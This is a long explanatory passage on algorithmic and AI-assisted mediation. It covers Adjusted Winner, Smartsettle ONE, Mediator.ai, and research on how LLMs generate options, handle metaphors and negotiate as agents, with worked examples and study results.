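When the system had no suitable precedent, it compared possible contracts using estimates of how much each side valued each goal. It also had remedies for unusual situations. If the company was badly managed, for instance, one general remedy was to have someone oversee the managers. In a labour dispute, this could mean putting union members on the board, an option that a table of wage offers would not have included.

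Sycara (1988), in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, describes PERSUADER's arguments as a way to change the parties' utilities, the numbers that represent what they value, until the parties converge on a compromise. *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991) adds that the program negotiated with the company and the union separately, as a human mediator does in a caucus, and tried to change how they perceived the issues. So even in the 1980s, formal systems did not have to treat preferences as fixed.

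A program that moves people's preferences towards agreement could do so by misleading them, though. A union might accept a lower wage for a good reason, such as learning something about the company's finances, or because the mediator made the alternative sound worse than it was, and both negotiations would end in a signed contract. Sycara's *Resolving Adversarial Conflicts* explains that PERSUADER worked on hypothetical negotiations. Its arguments therefore changed the preferences of a modelled union, which is weak evidence about what would persuade people.

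### Adjusted Winner

In the 1990s, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed a more mathematical procedure, Adjusted Winner, for dividing goods or issues between two people. Each person secretly distributes 100 points among the items. New York University, which patented the procedure, hosts worked examples on its *Adjusted Winner* site. In one, Carol and Bob are getting divorced.

| Item | Carol's points | Bob's points |
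|---|---|---|
| Retirement account | 50 | 40 |
| Home | 20 | 30 |
| Summer cottage | 15 | 10 |
| Investments | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 5 | 10 |

1. Give each item to whoever put more points on it. Carol gets the retirement account and the cottage, for 65 points. Bob gets the home and the other items, for 40.
2. Give tied items to the person who is behind. The investments bring Bob to 50.
3. For each of Carol's items, divide her points by Bob's. The retirement account gives 50/40 = 1.25 and the cottage 15/10 = 1.5. The lower number marks the cheaper transfer, because Carol gives up 1.25 points of the account for each point that Bob gains.
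4. Transfer the cheapest item until the totals are equal. If Bob receives a fraction *p* of the account, then 50 + 40p = 15 + 50(1 − p), so p = 1/6.

Both people end up with about 56.7 points, more than half of the total each could have had. In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) proved that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that guarantees equal totals, splits at most one item, and leaves no way to make one person better off without hurting the other. The division is also *envy-free*, meaning neither person would rather have the other's share.

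Nash's formula gives a different answer. If having no agreement is worth nothing to either of them, the product of their points is largest when Bob gets only one fortieth of the retirement account, which leaves Carol with 63.75 points and Bob with 51. Adjusted Winner makes the worse-off person as well off as possible, while Nash's formula allows some inequality because moving more of the account to Bob would take more points from Carol than it would give him. Both methods are defensible, but Carol would get about seven more points under Nash's. Someone has to choose the formula, and the couple may disagree about that too.

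All of these guarantees assume that people report their points honestly. Suppose Carol values a Matisse at 75 and a Picasso at 25, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both are honest, each gets their favourite painting and 75 points. But if Carol knows Bob's numbers, she can claim that the Matisse is worth only 26 to her. She still wins it, appears to be far behind, and receives a third of the Picasso as compensation. She ends up with about 83 points by her true values, and Bob gets 50.

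According to the NYU site, such cheating is seldom a practical problem because cheats need precise information about the other person. But the site also says that divorcing couples often know each other's preferences rather well, so this reassurance is weaker for divorce, the case the procedure's inventors had most in mind. If Bob tries the same trick at the same time, he puts 74 points on the Matisse and 26 on the Picasso. The procedure then gives each person the painting they value less. Each gets only 25 points by their true valuation, although their declared totals look fair at 74 each.

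Aziz and colleagues found some limits to the damage. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, there is always an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither person gains by switching to another. In any such equilibrium, the true total is at least three quarters of what honesty would have produced. However, an angry couple who fill in the form once may never find an equilibrium.

Some evidence suggests that people like procedures of this kind. In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer tested the old rule that one person divides and the other chooses, along with two newer methods similar to Adjusted Winner. Participants in the experiment largely preferred one of the newer methods, adjusted Knaster.

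A more ordinary difficulty is that many things can't be split. *Adjusted Winner* (Bredereck, Briman and colleagues, 2026) gives rented flats and family heirlooms as examples, and proposes selling some items and dividing the money. In one case, Alex and Belle would have to split a vintage Rolex to make their totals equal. Selling it for 50 and giving Alex 8 and Belle 42 leaves each with 52. Many couples would have thought of selling the watch, but the original procedure had no step for it.

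Adjusted Winner also assumes that the value of each item doesn't depend on who gets the others. But a parent may want the house only if the children will live there, so its value depends on who gets custody. One example on the NYU site treats sole custody of a boy called John as an item worth 65 points to his mother and 25 to his father. The mother gets custody, the father gets his way on alimony, and the house is split, with 60% going to him and 40% to her. Each parent finishes with 69 points. The arithmetic is correct, but John doesn't get to assign any points, and the form has no option for him to split the week between his parents.

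The inventors acknowledge much of this. According to the NYU site, parties to a dispute about issues instead of goods must first agree on what the issues are and what winning each one means, and "there is no mechanical procedure" for that. The site advises breaking a quarrel over salary into basic pay, overtime, pensions and medical benefits, which the two sides may value differently. Everything after the parties assign points is calculation, so the dialogue happens before Adjusted Winner starts and determines how much there is to trade.

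Aziz and colleagues report that other researchers found the Camp David agreement to be close to what Adjusted Winner would have predicted. This counts in favour of the procedure as a standard of fairness. But the comparison requires a list of issues, and the diplomats had already done much of their work before anyone could draw one up.

### Smartsettle ONE

In February 2019 a teacher in England and a student were three months into a court case over about £2,000 in unpaid course fees. Neither had a lawyer. They had exchanged offers and tried a short telephone mediation without settling. The teacher asked the mediator Graham Ross to set up Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian *blind bidding* program, as Ross recounts in infolaw's *Smart settlement*. The Law Gazette reported Ross's claim that they settled within an hour of first using it, and that this was the first case in a public court in England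 and Wales settled by an algorithm.

Each party makes offers by moving a flag along a slider, as often as they like, and the program keeps some of the bids secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teacher would accept £1,200 and the student would pay £1,500. Both would rather settle than go to court, but whoever reveals their limit first can expect the other to insist on it. A program that has both limits can report that a deal is possible without revealing either. According to rightsnet, a British site for welfare rights advisers, the final figure falls within both parties' ranges and favours the party who makes more effort to settle.

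This rule is meant to shorten what Peter Holt and Smartsettle's inventor, Ernest Thiessen, call the negotiation "dance". In *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (2017), they argue that rewarding good behaviour would save insurers and claimants time and legal fees and do less harm to their relationship.

Smartsettle ONE involves almost no ordinary dialogue. The parties communicate through numbers, and the program calculates when to nudge them and where to settle. When a single sum of money is at stake, there are no trade-offs to find, so the program can only find an overlap in what the parties would accept that they had missed because they were suspicious of each other. That may be enough to settle a stalled money claim. Someone still has to set the range first. Law360's *Settlement of legal dispute using B.C.-produced robot mediator called first ever* quotes an explanation that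 the method works once knowledgeable people have done this, and that it is little use to a negotiator who holds back in order to win.

The published accounts of the case rely on Ross, who had known Thiessen for several years. There is no particular reason to doubt that the parties settled quickly, but this is one case, and people heard about it because it succeeded. It doesn't show how often blind bidding fails, or whether a second telephone call would have worked too. A bidding program also wouldn't reveal that the student had refused to pay because the course was bad, or that the teacher would have taken less money in exchange for a good review.

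### Mediator.ai

The newest system in this line, Mediator.ai, tries to automate the conversation as well. It launched in 2026, and its founder described it in *Show HN*, posted on the technology forum Hacker News under the username sanity. The founder got the idea from hiring a mediator to help with a prenuptial agreement. The founder found the meetings useful but unsystematic, then came across Nash's formula and wondered why nobody seemed to use it. The formula is hard to apply because people can't put a number on every possible contract, and even experts struggle to.

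LLMs aren't good at producing such numbers either, according to the founder, but they are good at comparing two drafts. Mediator.ai therefore works roughly like this:

1. An LLM interviews each party separately about what they want.
2. It compares draft agreements in the light of each interview, and the program turns the comparisons into estimated values.
3. A *genetic algorithm* searches for a better draft. It keeps a pool of candidates, produces variations on the ones that score best and repeats the process.
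4. The parties receive the draft that the program rates as most acceptable to both by Nash's standard.

Mediator.ai uses dialogue only in the interview, and the rest of the process is calculation. Either party can refuse the draft, unlike with the AI Arbitrator, which is a tool for deciding cases. But the parties don't talk to each other through the program, so neither gets to hear the other's reasons and reconsider.

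The second step can pick a different winner even when nobody's ranking changes. Suppose Marta and Joe, the quarrelling flatmates, have three draft agreements, and having no agreement is worth nothing to either. The first draft is worth 3 to Marta and 8 to Joe, and the third is worth 8 to Marta and 3 to Joe, so each has a product of 24. The second is worth 5 to Joe. If it is also worth 5 to Marta, its product is 25 and it wins, but if it is worth 4 to her, its product is 20 and it loses. Marta ranks the drafts in the same order in both cases, so even accurate comparisons of which draft she prefers can't determine the winner unless they also carry information about how much she prefers it.

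*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* proposes a mediator that needs only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal, not the values each party assigns to outcomes. The results don't depend on how a party scales its preferences. The guarantees require options that vary smoothly, so the method suits disputes over hours or money better than disputes over the wording of a contract.

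Mediator.ai has one real advantage over Adjusted Winner. People don't have to list the options, and the search can produce terms that neither side proposed. The demonstration on its website uses a fictional bakery whose owners, Maya and Daniel, had agreed to share it equally. Daniel has taken a second job, which also pays the rent on the flat they share, and Maya now wants 70% of the business. The program's draft gives her 60% and lets Daniel regain half if he returns to the bakery full time. Several readers on Hacker News saw only the midpoint between 50% and 70%. Another said that the option to regain half mattered more than the opening percentage, and I'd call that the better reading if there were evidence that two real owners would accept it.

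Another reader asked how the two could keep working together now that Daniel knows Maya thinks she deserves 70%. The search can take his resentment into account only if he mentions it in the interview, and even then it can only look for terms that make up for it. If he instead wants Maya to acknowledge that he paid her rent, she would have to do that herself.

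## Tests of inventing options and reasoning with metaphor

Mediator.ai searches through draft agreements, so its answer can't be better than the best draft its language model writes. Any AI mediator that suggests solutions has the same limit. Researchers have tested how well LLMs invent options when there are no angry people to deal with and no hidden interests to draw out. They have also tested how LLMs handle metaphor, which mediators use to change how people see a conflict.

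### A third option

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, built MoralAltDataset, a collection of 307 moral dilemmas, to test whether people and LLMs look beyond the two choices given. In 156 of the dilemmas, a person has to choose a side in a human conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote these from summaries of film plots. In the other 151, an AI system has to decide what to do, for example in a hospital or a school.

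Each dilemma comes with two extra options of about 25 words. One is a *compromise*, which keeps at least one central aim from each side and gives a concrete rule for trading them off. The other *reframes* the conflict by introducing a new moral principle, a person the original choices overlooked, or a different time scale or institution. For example, if a brother wants to sell the family farm and his sister wants to keep it, one compromise would be to keep it for two years and sell if it loses money in both. One reframing would be to lease the land to a young farmer who can't afford to buy any, someone neither sibling had considered.

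Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas, supervised so that they couldn't use AI. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 LLMs then picked the most appropriate of the four options for each dilemma.

| Who chose, and what | When people wrote the extra options | When GPT-5 wrote them |
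|---|---|---|
| People: compromise | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| People: reframed | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| People: either | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| LLMs: compromise | 25.9% | 52.1% |
| LLMs: reframed | 15.0% | 29.9% |
| LLMs: either | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Random choice would pick an extra option half the time. People picked extra options more often than that, and at almost the same rate whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The models picked the human-written extra options less often than chance and GPT-5's far more often. The gap was about 41 points for the other models too, so GPT-5 wasn't just favouring its own work, although the gap was only 14 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

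Choi and colleagues point out that people and GPT-5 wrote third options for different dilemmas, so GPT-5 may have been given the dilemmas where a third option made more sense. But people's choices barely differed between the two sets, which counts against this explanation. A more likely explanation is that LLMs prefer LLM writing. GPT-5 had also written or reworded the two original options for all the dilemmas, so when people wrote the third option, the models were comparing human prose with GPT-5's. This would be easy to check by having the models choose between a human-written and a GPT-5-written option for the same dilemma.

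If this explanation is right, it is a problem for software that both writes and ranks proposals. For example, if Maya, the baker in Mediator.ai's demonstration, typed up her own idea for sharing the business, an LLM judge might mark it down because of her writing style.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The models had to consider whether each option was ethical, whether it was feasible and whether it helped to resolve the conflict, and the last criterion favours compromise. With a neutral prompt, all 12 retested models picked the extra options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66.1% to 53.4%. An AI mediator's preference for compromise may therefore come largely from how its prompt is written.

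The extra options also changed which values the choices expressed. In the dilemmas from film plots, the share for freedom, meaning respect for people's autonomy, fell by 7.1 percentage points among GPT-5's choices and 7.5 among Claude Opus 4.5's, but by only 0.8 among people's. That would be a bad habit in a mediator, who is supposed to leave the decision to the parties. (An LLM did the classifying, using 16 broad categories, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.)

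Other studies have also found that people like a third way. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment on wartime dilemmas in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. They also cite a study of the trolley problem in which people were much less willing to sacrifice a stranger when they could sacrifice themselves instead. Teachers who rule out such answers, as Sandel did, aren't measuring what people would do with more options.

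Choi and colleagues tested whether models can think of good options, which is harder than choosing them. They had models write their own alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that people had already worked on. Sixty-one raters on the survey platform Prolific compared a sample of these alternatives two at a time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each writer's alternatives won.

| Writer | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
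|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 33.8 |

The people lost most of their comparisons. GPT-5 was the best at reframing but lost its lead on feasibility, where its reframed options did about as well as the human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won fewer comparisons overall and more on feasibility. So the loss in practicality is mainly a difference among the models, and only Qwen's reframed options did clearly worse than people's. (With four writers, each column should add up to about 200. The last comes to 180, so it may leave out ties or contain a mistake.)

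Evaluators trained in the task mostly agreed. They gave GPT-5's reframed options 90 out of 100 for changing the structure of the dilemma, and the human ones 60. The scores for whether the action was possible within the scenario were much closer, at 79.5 and 76. Philosophy specialists also scored the models' reframed options above the human ones on checklists for duty, usefulness and virtue.

This is a strong result for the models, but the human writers weren't mediators. They had half an hour of training and a target of at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or about eight minutes to think of and write two alternatives for each dilemma. The scoring also rewarded options for fitting the researchers' definitions of compromise and reframing, and LLMs follow such definitions closely.

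No one in the experiment was affected by the result either. Evaluators estimated whether the people in a scenario would cooperate, much as a stranger might guess whether the sister would agree to lease the farm. She might refuse because she wants to farm it herself, which a mediator would learn only by talking to her. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes live disputes in which LLM mediators attempted the narrower task of finding trades among issues the parties had already named.

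### Ten ideas or one idea ten times

Parties often reject the first two suggestions, so a mediator needs options that differ from one another. Suppose each idea has a 20% chance of suiting both sides. If ten ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the ten are variations on a single idea, so that all succeed or all fail, the chance is 20%.

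The best evidence on this comes from product design. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas that business students had produced in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4. The brief was a physical product for college students, priced at $50 or less. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

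GPT-4 clearly outperformed the students. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's, and 49.3% when GPT-4 had also seen six successful examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Ratings barely changed when an LLM rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, so fluent prose doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage.

As a set, though, GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. To measure this, researchers turn each idea into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an *embedding*, and calculate how closely the lists for two ideas point in the same direction. Subtracting the average similarity from 1 gives a diversity score. Terwiesch and colleagues used it to compare many ways of producing 100 ideas, including these:

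| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, playing randomly generated people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| Ideas that an LLM had twice made "bolder" | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, a fresh conversation for each idea | 0.452 |

Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept returning to a few features it treated as bold, such as a scent, which it gave to surprisingly many of the products. Starting a new conversation every time got the lowest score. An LLM writing a list has its earlier suggestions in context and can move on from them, whereas a hundred fresh conversations tend to produce the same first idea. If the brother and sister each asked a chatbot privately what to do about the farm, they might well get the same answer. That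 could help them, since people may find a proposal easier to accept when they have each arrived at it separately, but a mediator who wants variety should ask for a long list.

The third and fourth rows are more encouraging for mediation. GPT-4o's ideas became nearly as varied as the students' when it had different people to imagine or specific human needs to meet. A good mediator has plenty of both, because the parties have usually spent an hour explaining what they want before they start on options. However, Terwiesch and colleagues studied product ideas and didn't test whether the details of a quarrel would make proposed settlements more varied.

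Pooling models beat the best single model in the comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, by only 0.007. Most of the benefit may come from not relying on one narrow model, such as o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers. *IDEAFix* (2026) supports this reading. It found that better prompts and briefs made individual ideas more unusual, but the ideas from different models still clustered together.

Another method is to ask for more ideas. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of ideas GPT-4o generated from 100 to 1,000, its ideas came steadily closer to covering everything the students had thought of, with no sign of levelling off, though a few student ideas remained far from anything it produced. This method would suit software that can discard hundreds of drafts in private better than a human mediator reading options aloud to two people.

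The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Human groups searched more widely partly by including ideas that nobody wanted. A mediator can often accept some bad options, because each takes only a minute to discuss and the parties need only one good one, but an option that insults somebody does more harm.

Terwiesch and colleagues found the same pattern in data from three earlier studies. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, reports that people who worked with AI produced less diverse ideas than people who worked alone, by about 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the data on diversity were limited and mostly covered GPT-4. Most of the newest models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, which date from early 2025, produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4,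 so the gap may have narrowed since.

### What a metaphor can do to a quarrel

The brother and sister would probably think of different options if they stopped treating the farm as an inheritance to divide. In *Generative Metaphor*, the philosopher Donald Schön (1979) argued that the hard part of many disputes is deciding what the problem is, and that people often do this through metaphors without noticing. In one of his examples, product developers had a new synthetic paintbrush that applied paint unevenly. One of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. The developers then shifted their attention from the bristles to the spaces between them, where the paint flows, and found ways to improve those spaces. Schön calls such a metaphor *generative* because it produces new ways of seeing something and new solutions.

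Schön's main subject was housing policy. Planners who described a slum as blighted thought of it as diseased, and the obvious cure was to clear it and rebuild. Others saw the same streets as a natural community, whose neighbours and shops people relied on, and wanted to protect it. More facts about the buildings wouldn't settle the argument, because each side's metaphor determined which facts seemed relevant. Schön proposed that people notice the metaphors and work towards a new description that kept something from both.

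A year later, in *Metaphors We Live By*, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued more broadly that metaphor is part of thought as well as language, and that people understand abstract things in terms of more concrete ones. English speakers, for example, talk about argument as a war in which they attack a position, defend it and shoot down objections. Lakoff and Johnson ask readers to imagine a culture where people see argument as a dance, in which the partners try to perform well together. If they are right about metaphor, we should expect a mediator's choice of words to matter a good deal.

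In the best-known experimental test, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city, which compared crime to either a beast or a virus. According to *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the beast metaphor pushes people towards punishment and control, while the virus metaphor pushes them towards prevention and root causes such as jobs and schools. The same paper reports that the metaphors push LLMs' recommendations in these directions too. An AI mediator could therefore adopt a metaphor from whichever party speaks first and favour the solution it suggests.

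Follow-up experiments on the human result have been mixed. Gerard Steen, Christian Burgers and Gudrun Reijnierse (2014) included a version of the report without a metaphor and found that the metaphor had no effect on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied with new experiments that again showed an effect, and argued that whether one appears depends partly on public opinion about crime and the list of policies on offer. A single word in a paragraph probably has a small effect that doesn't always show up in experiments. We can't infer much from this about mediation, where people may use the same metaphor for hours and build proposals on it.

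Real conversations are messier but more relevant. The linguist Lynne Cameron studied recorded talks between Jo Berry, whose father died in the IRA's 1984 bombing of a Brighton hotel, and Patrick Magee, who had planted the bomb. They used metaphors of journeys and building bridges, and each took up and adapted the other's. Cameron's work shows how two people with good reason to avoid each other built up a shared way of talking. But it can't show that the metaphors brought them together, because both had already chosen to meet, and people may borrow each other's words because they are starting to understand each other.

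The metaphors in these talks came from the speakers. A mediator has to understand the parties' metaphors and may sometimes want to offer a new one. LLM researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

### Understanding a metaphor

In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven models with public weights on five collections of sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. For example, if someone's mind is a steel trap, it follows that she remembers everything. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got 85% to 95% of the pairs right, depending on the collection, when given worked examples and told to reason step by step.

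Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri doubt that this reflects much understanding of metaphor. They had another LLM rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language, which should have made the task easier, but Qwen2.5-72B did 1 to 7 percentage points worse on every collection. The literal versions were longer and shared less wording with their partner sentences, so Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphorical content does.

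Overlap could help because, when two sentences are nearly identical, a model has only to judge the one word that changed. The pairs in four of the collections were mostly made by swapping a few words. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri measured overlap by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other.

| Collection (original metaphors) | Average edit distance | Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy |
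|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5% |

Accuracy falls as the distance grows in the first four rows, as their explanation predicts. The last collection doesn't fit that explanation, because the model did better on it than on two of the others even though it has by far the longest sentences and the least overlap. It is also the only one that uses naturally occurring text, which is closest to what people say in a dispute.

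The literal rewrites are also an unreliable comparison, because some still contained metaphors, such as calling a mind "sharp", and others changed the meaning. In one, a woman who had been Chanel's muse became a model who had worked for the company, and Qwen2.5-72B lost a point even though it was right that a model needn't be a muse. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri acknowledge that someone should check such paraphrases by hand. Their results show that high scores on these collections are poor evidence of understanding, but not that the language models lack it.

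Other evidence is more favorable to LLMs. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which human judges preferred GPT-4's interpretations of new literary metaphors to those of college students. GPT-4 could not rely on overlap in that task because it had to write an explanation instead of comparing two sentences, though the judges may have been responding to its polished style. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether success on such tasks reflects understanding or shallow shortcuts. No known study has repeated the overlap test on the much stronger models of late 2026.

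For many purposes in mediation, how a model works out what a metaphor means hardly matters, as long as it responds sensibly. If a woman says that her brother has been keeping score since they were children, an AI mediator should recognise that she isn't talking about a game and ask what he has been counting. The more serious risk is that the model relies on a shortcut that works on common expressions but fails on those used only within a family.

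### Producing a metaphor

LLMs do well on tests that ask for a single clever phrase. Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025), in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave 24 people and 24 LLMs eight tasks that involved coining words and using metaphors. The LLMs scored higher than the people for originality, elaboration and flexibility, and did better in six of the eight tasks. A computer program scored the answers, so this doesn't show that readers would have liked them.

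As with product ideas, the lack of variety in AI-generated metaphors becomes clear when many answers are compared. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. They argue that different models have converged on similar ideas, so pooling models may add little variety.

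Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and dispute the description. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, and a long tail of rarer ones, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and in 90.2% of a set of older answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Both papers give a mediator little reason to expect a fresh image from these models.

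Schaeffer and colleagues have a stronger objection to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. An embedding model will rate any two answers to the same question as fairly similar, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Neither study collected metaphors from people, many of whom would also have said "river".

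Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. In 132 of the 750 answers about time, the model offered a list of metaphors, and most of the rare ones appeared only in those lists. This suggests that a mediator could get more varied metaphors by asking for ten and ignoring the first.

Dong and Yakura compared LLMs with people in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026). They had 644 people write metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a very messy room. One group worked alone. A second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of their own. A third wrote a metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it.

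When people saw GPT-4o's metaphors before answering, their answers as a group became more alike. When GPT-4o helped only with the explanations, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people working alone, but the explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced a more varied set of answers than native speakers did, but this advantage was no longer detectable when GPT-4o supplied the ideas.

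Dong and Yakura then tried to simulate the whole group by having LLMs play the participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75.3% of the diversity of the people who had worked alone. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, increased diversity until the text became incoherent. One model came closer to human diversity, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

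Writers still had a good reason to accept the AI's ideas, because raters who didn't know which metaphors had involved AI found those in the second group more fitting and better explained on average. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors and smaller or absent among the best. For a mediator, the order of work matters most here, so the brother and sister should describe the farm in their own words before any software offers them a metaphor. If they grew up speaking another language at home, they should probably use that language.

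LLMs may also be weak on the physical side of metaphor. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) cites research that found they don't rely on sensory and bodily features when producing metaphors. People in conflict often talk about wounds, burdens and distance, so a model's suggestions could feel wrong to them even if the wording sounds right. It is hard to guess from tests on single sentences whether disputants would notice.

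### A metaphor that both sides accept

A metaphor can be apt and original and still be useless in mediation. Suppose a sister calls the family farm their parents' legacy, and her brother calls it an anchor around his neck. Her metaphor implies that they should keep the farm, and his implies that they should sell it. A mediator who adopts either one takes a side, probably without meaning to. A better metaphor might be an old tree that has to lose some branches to survive. That could lead them to sell the far fields and keep the house, if both accept the comparison. The brother might reject it if he thinks the farm is beyond saving.

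There is no known published test of whether an LLM can find a metaphor that both people in a dispute accept, although one may exist. The nearest work is *CC-Mediation* (2026), a collection of conflicts between people from different cultures. One strategy it covers is restating a quarrel in terms of a value that both sides hold, such as wanting a pleasant place to live. A shared value is safer than a metaphor because few people object to it, but it is also less likely to lead to anything new. Two neighbors can agree that they want a pleasant place to live and still argue about noise.

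A direct test would need pairs of people with a real disagreement. Each pair would get a metaphor from a model, a metaphor from a human mediator, or no metaphor. Those given a metaphor would say privately whether it was fair to them, and the researchers would count the new options each pair came up with afterwards. Acceptance alone would be too easy to achieve, because a bland metaphor like a shared journey offends nobody. The count of new options would show whether the metaphor was generative in Schön's sense, and the pairs without a metaphor would show how many new options people find just by continuing to talk.

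## Models bargaining with models

Even a good proposal for the family farm resolves the conflict only if the brother and sister both accept it. To study how parties reach agreement, many researchers have AI *agents* negotiate for both sides. An agent here is an LLM that acts for someone and follows written instructions about what that person wants. Researchers can run thousands of negotiations this way, and because they usually write both sets of instructions, they can calculate what each side gained.

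### Warmth, dominance and planning

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an international competition for AI negotiators. Earlier bargaining systems, such as Meta's "Deal or No Deal" and CICERO, had needed special training, but these entrants only had to write instructions for an existing LLM. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. The finished agents then met in a round robin, bargaining as buyer and seller over a chair, as landlord and tenant over a rental contract, and as recruiter and candidate over the terms of a job. The tournament included more than 180,000 negotiations.

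The Program on Negotiation, which hosted a presentation of the early results, lists three main scores. *Value claimed* is the proportion of the available value that an agent won for its side. *Value created* is the joint benefit, which matters most in the rental and job scenarios because they have several terms to trade. *Subjective value* is how satisfied the counterpart was. The counterpart was also an LLM, so this score is based on an LLM's output about the negotiation, not the satisfaction of a person bound by the contract.

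Warm agents, which were told to be friendly and show empathy, generally did better than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents were good at claiming value when they got a deal, but they ended in impasse more often. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0", which combined warmth and dominance, did well on all three scores. It was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it had learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal.

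Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. Teachers of negotiation have recommended this for decades, but few people would prepare this way before hundreds of negotiations in a row.

Entrants chose their own instructions, so warmth may be linked to success partly because people who thought to ask for empathy also gave better advice about price. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) tested the effect of warmth more directly by varying only the emotion that a buyer or seller agent had to display. Angry buyers got larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers got smaller concessions and the most deals. This fits the competition's results and makes it more likely that warmth itself helps.

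Warmth may help partly because developers train LLMs to be pleasant, and a pleasant model may respond well to pleasantness. Curhan also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

Therapist 2.0 is a slightly uncomfortable example for anyone who wants to build a mediator. It builds rapport and asks what people need, as human mediators do, but human mediators have no stake in the deal. Joe would be unwise to tell a warm agent working for Marta how little he cares about quiet hours, because the agent could use that to bargain against him.

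### Patience as a setting

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and earn nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. Liang and Xu compared the results with what is theoretically achievable in a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, given what each can infer from the other's offers.

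In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Models | Rounds to agree | Share of possible profit | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
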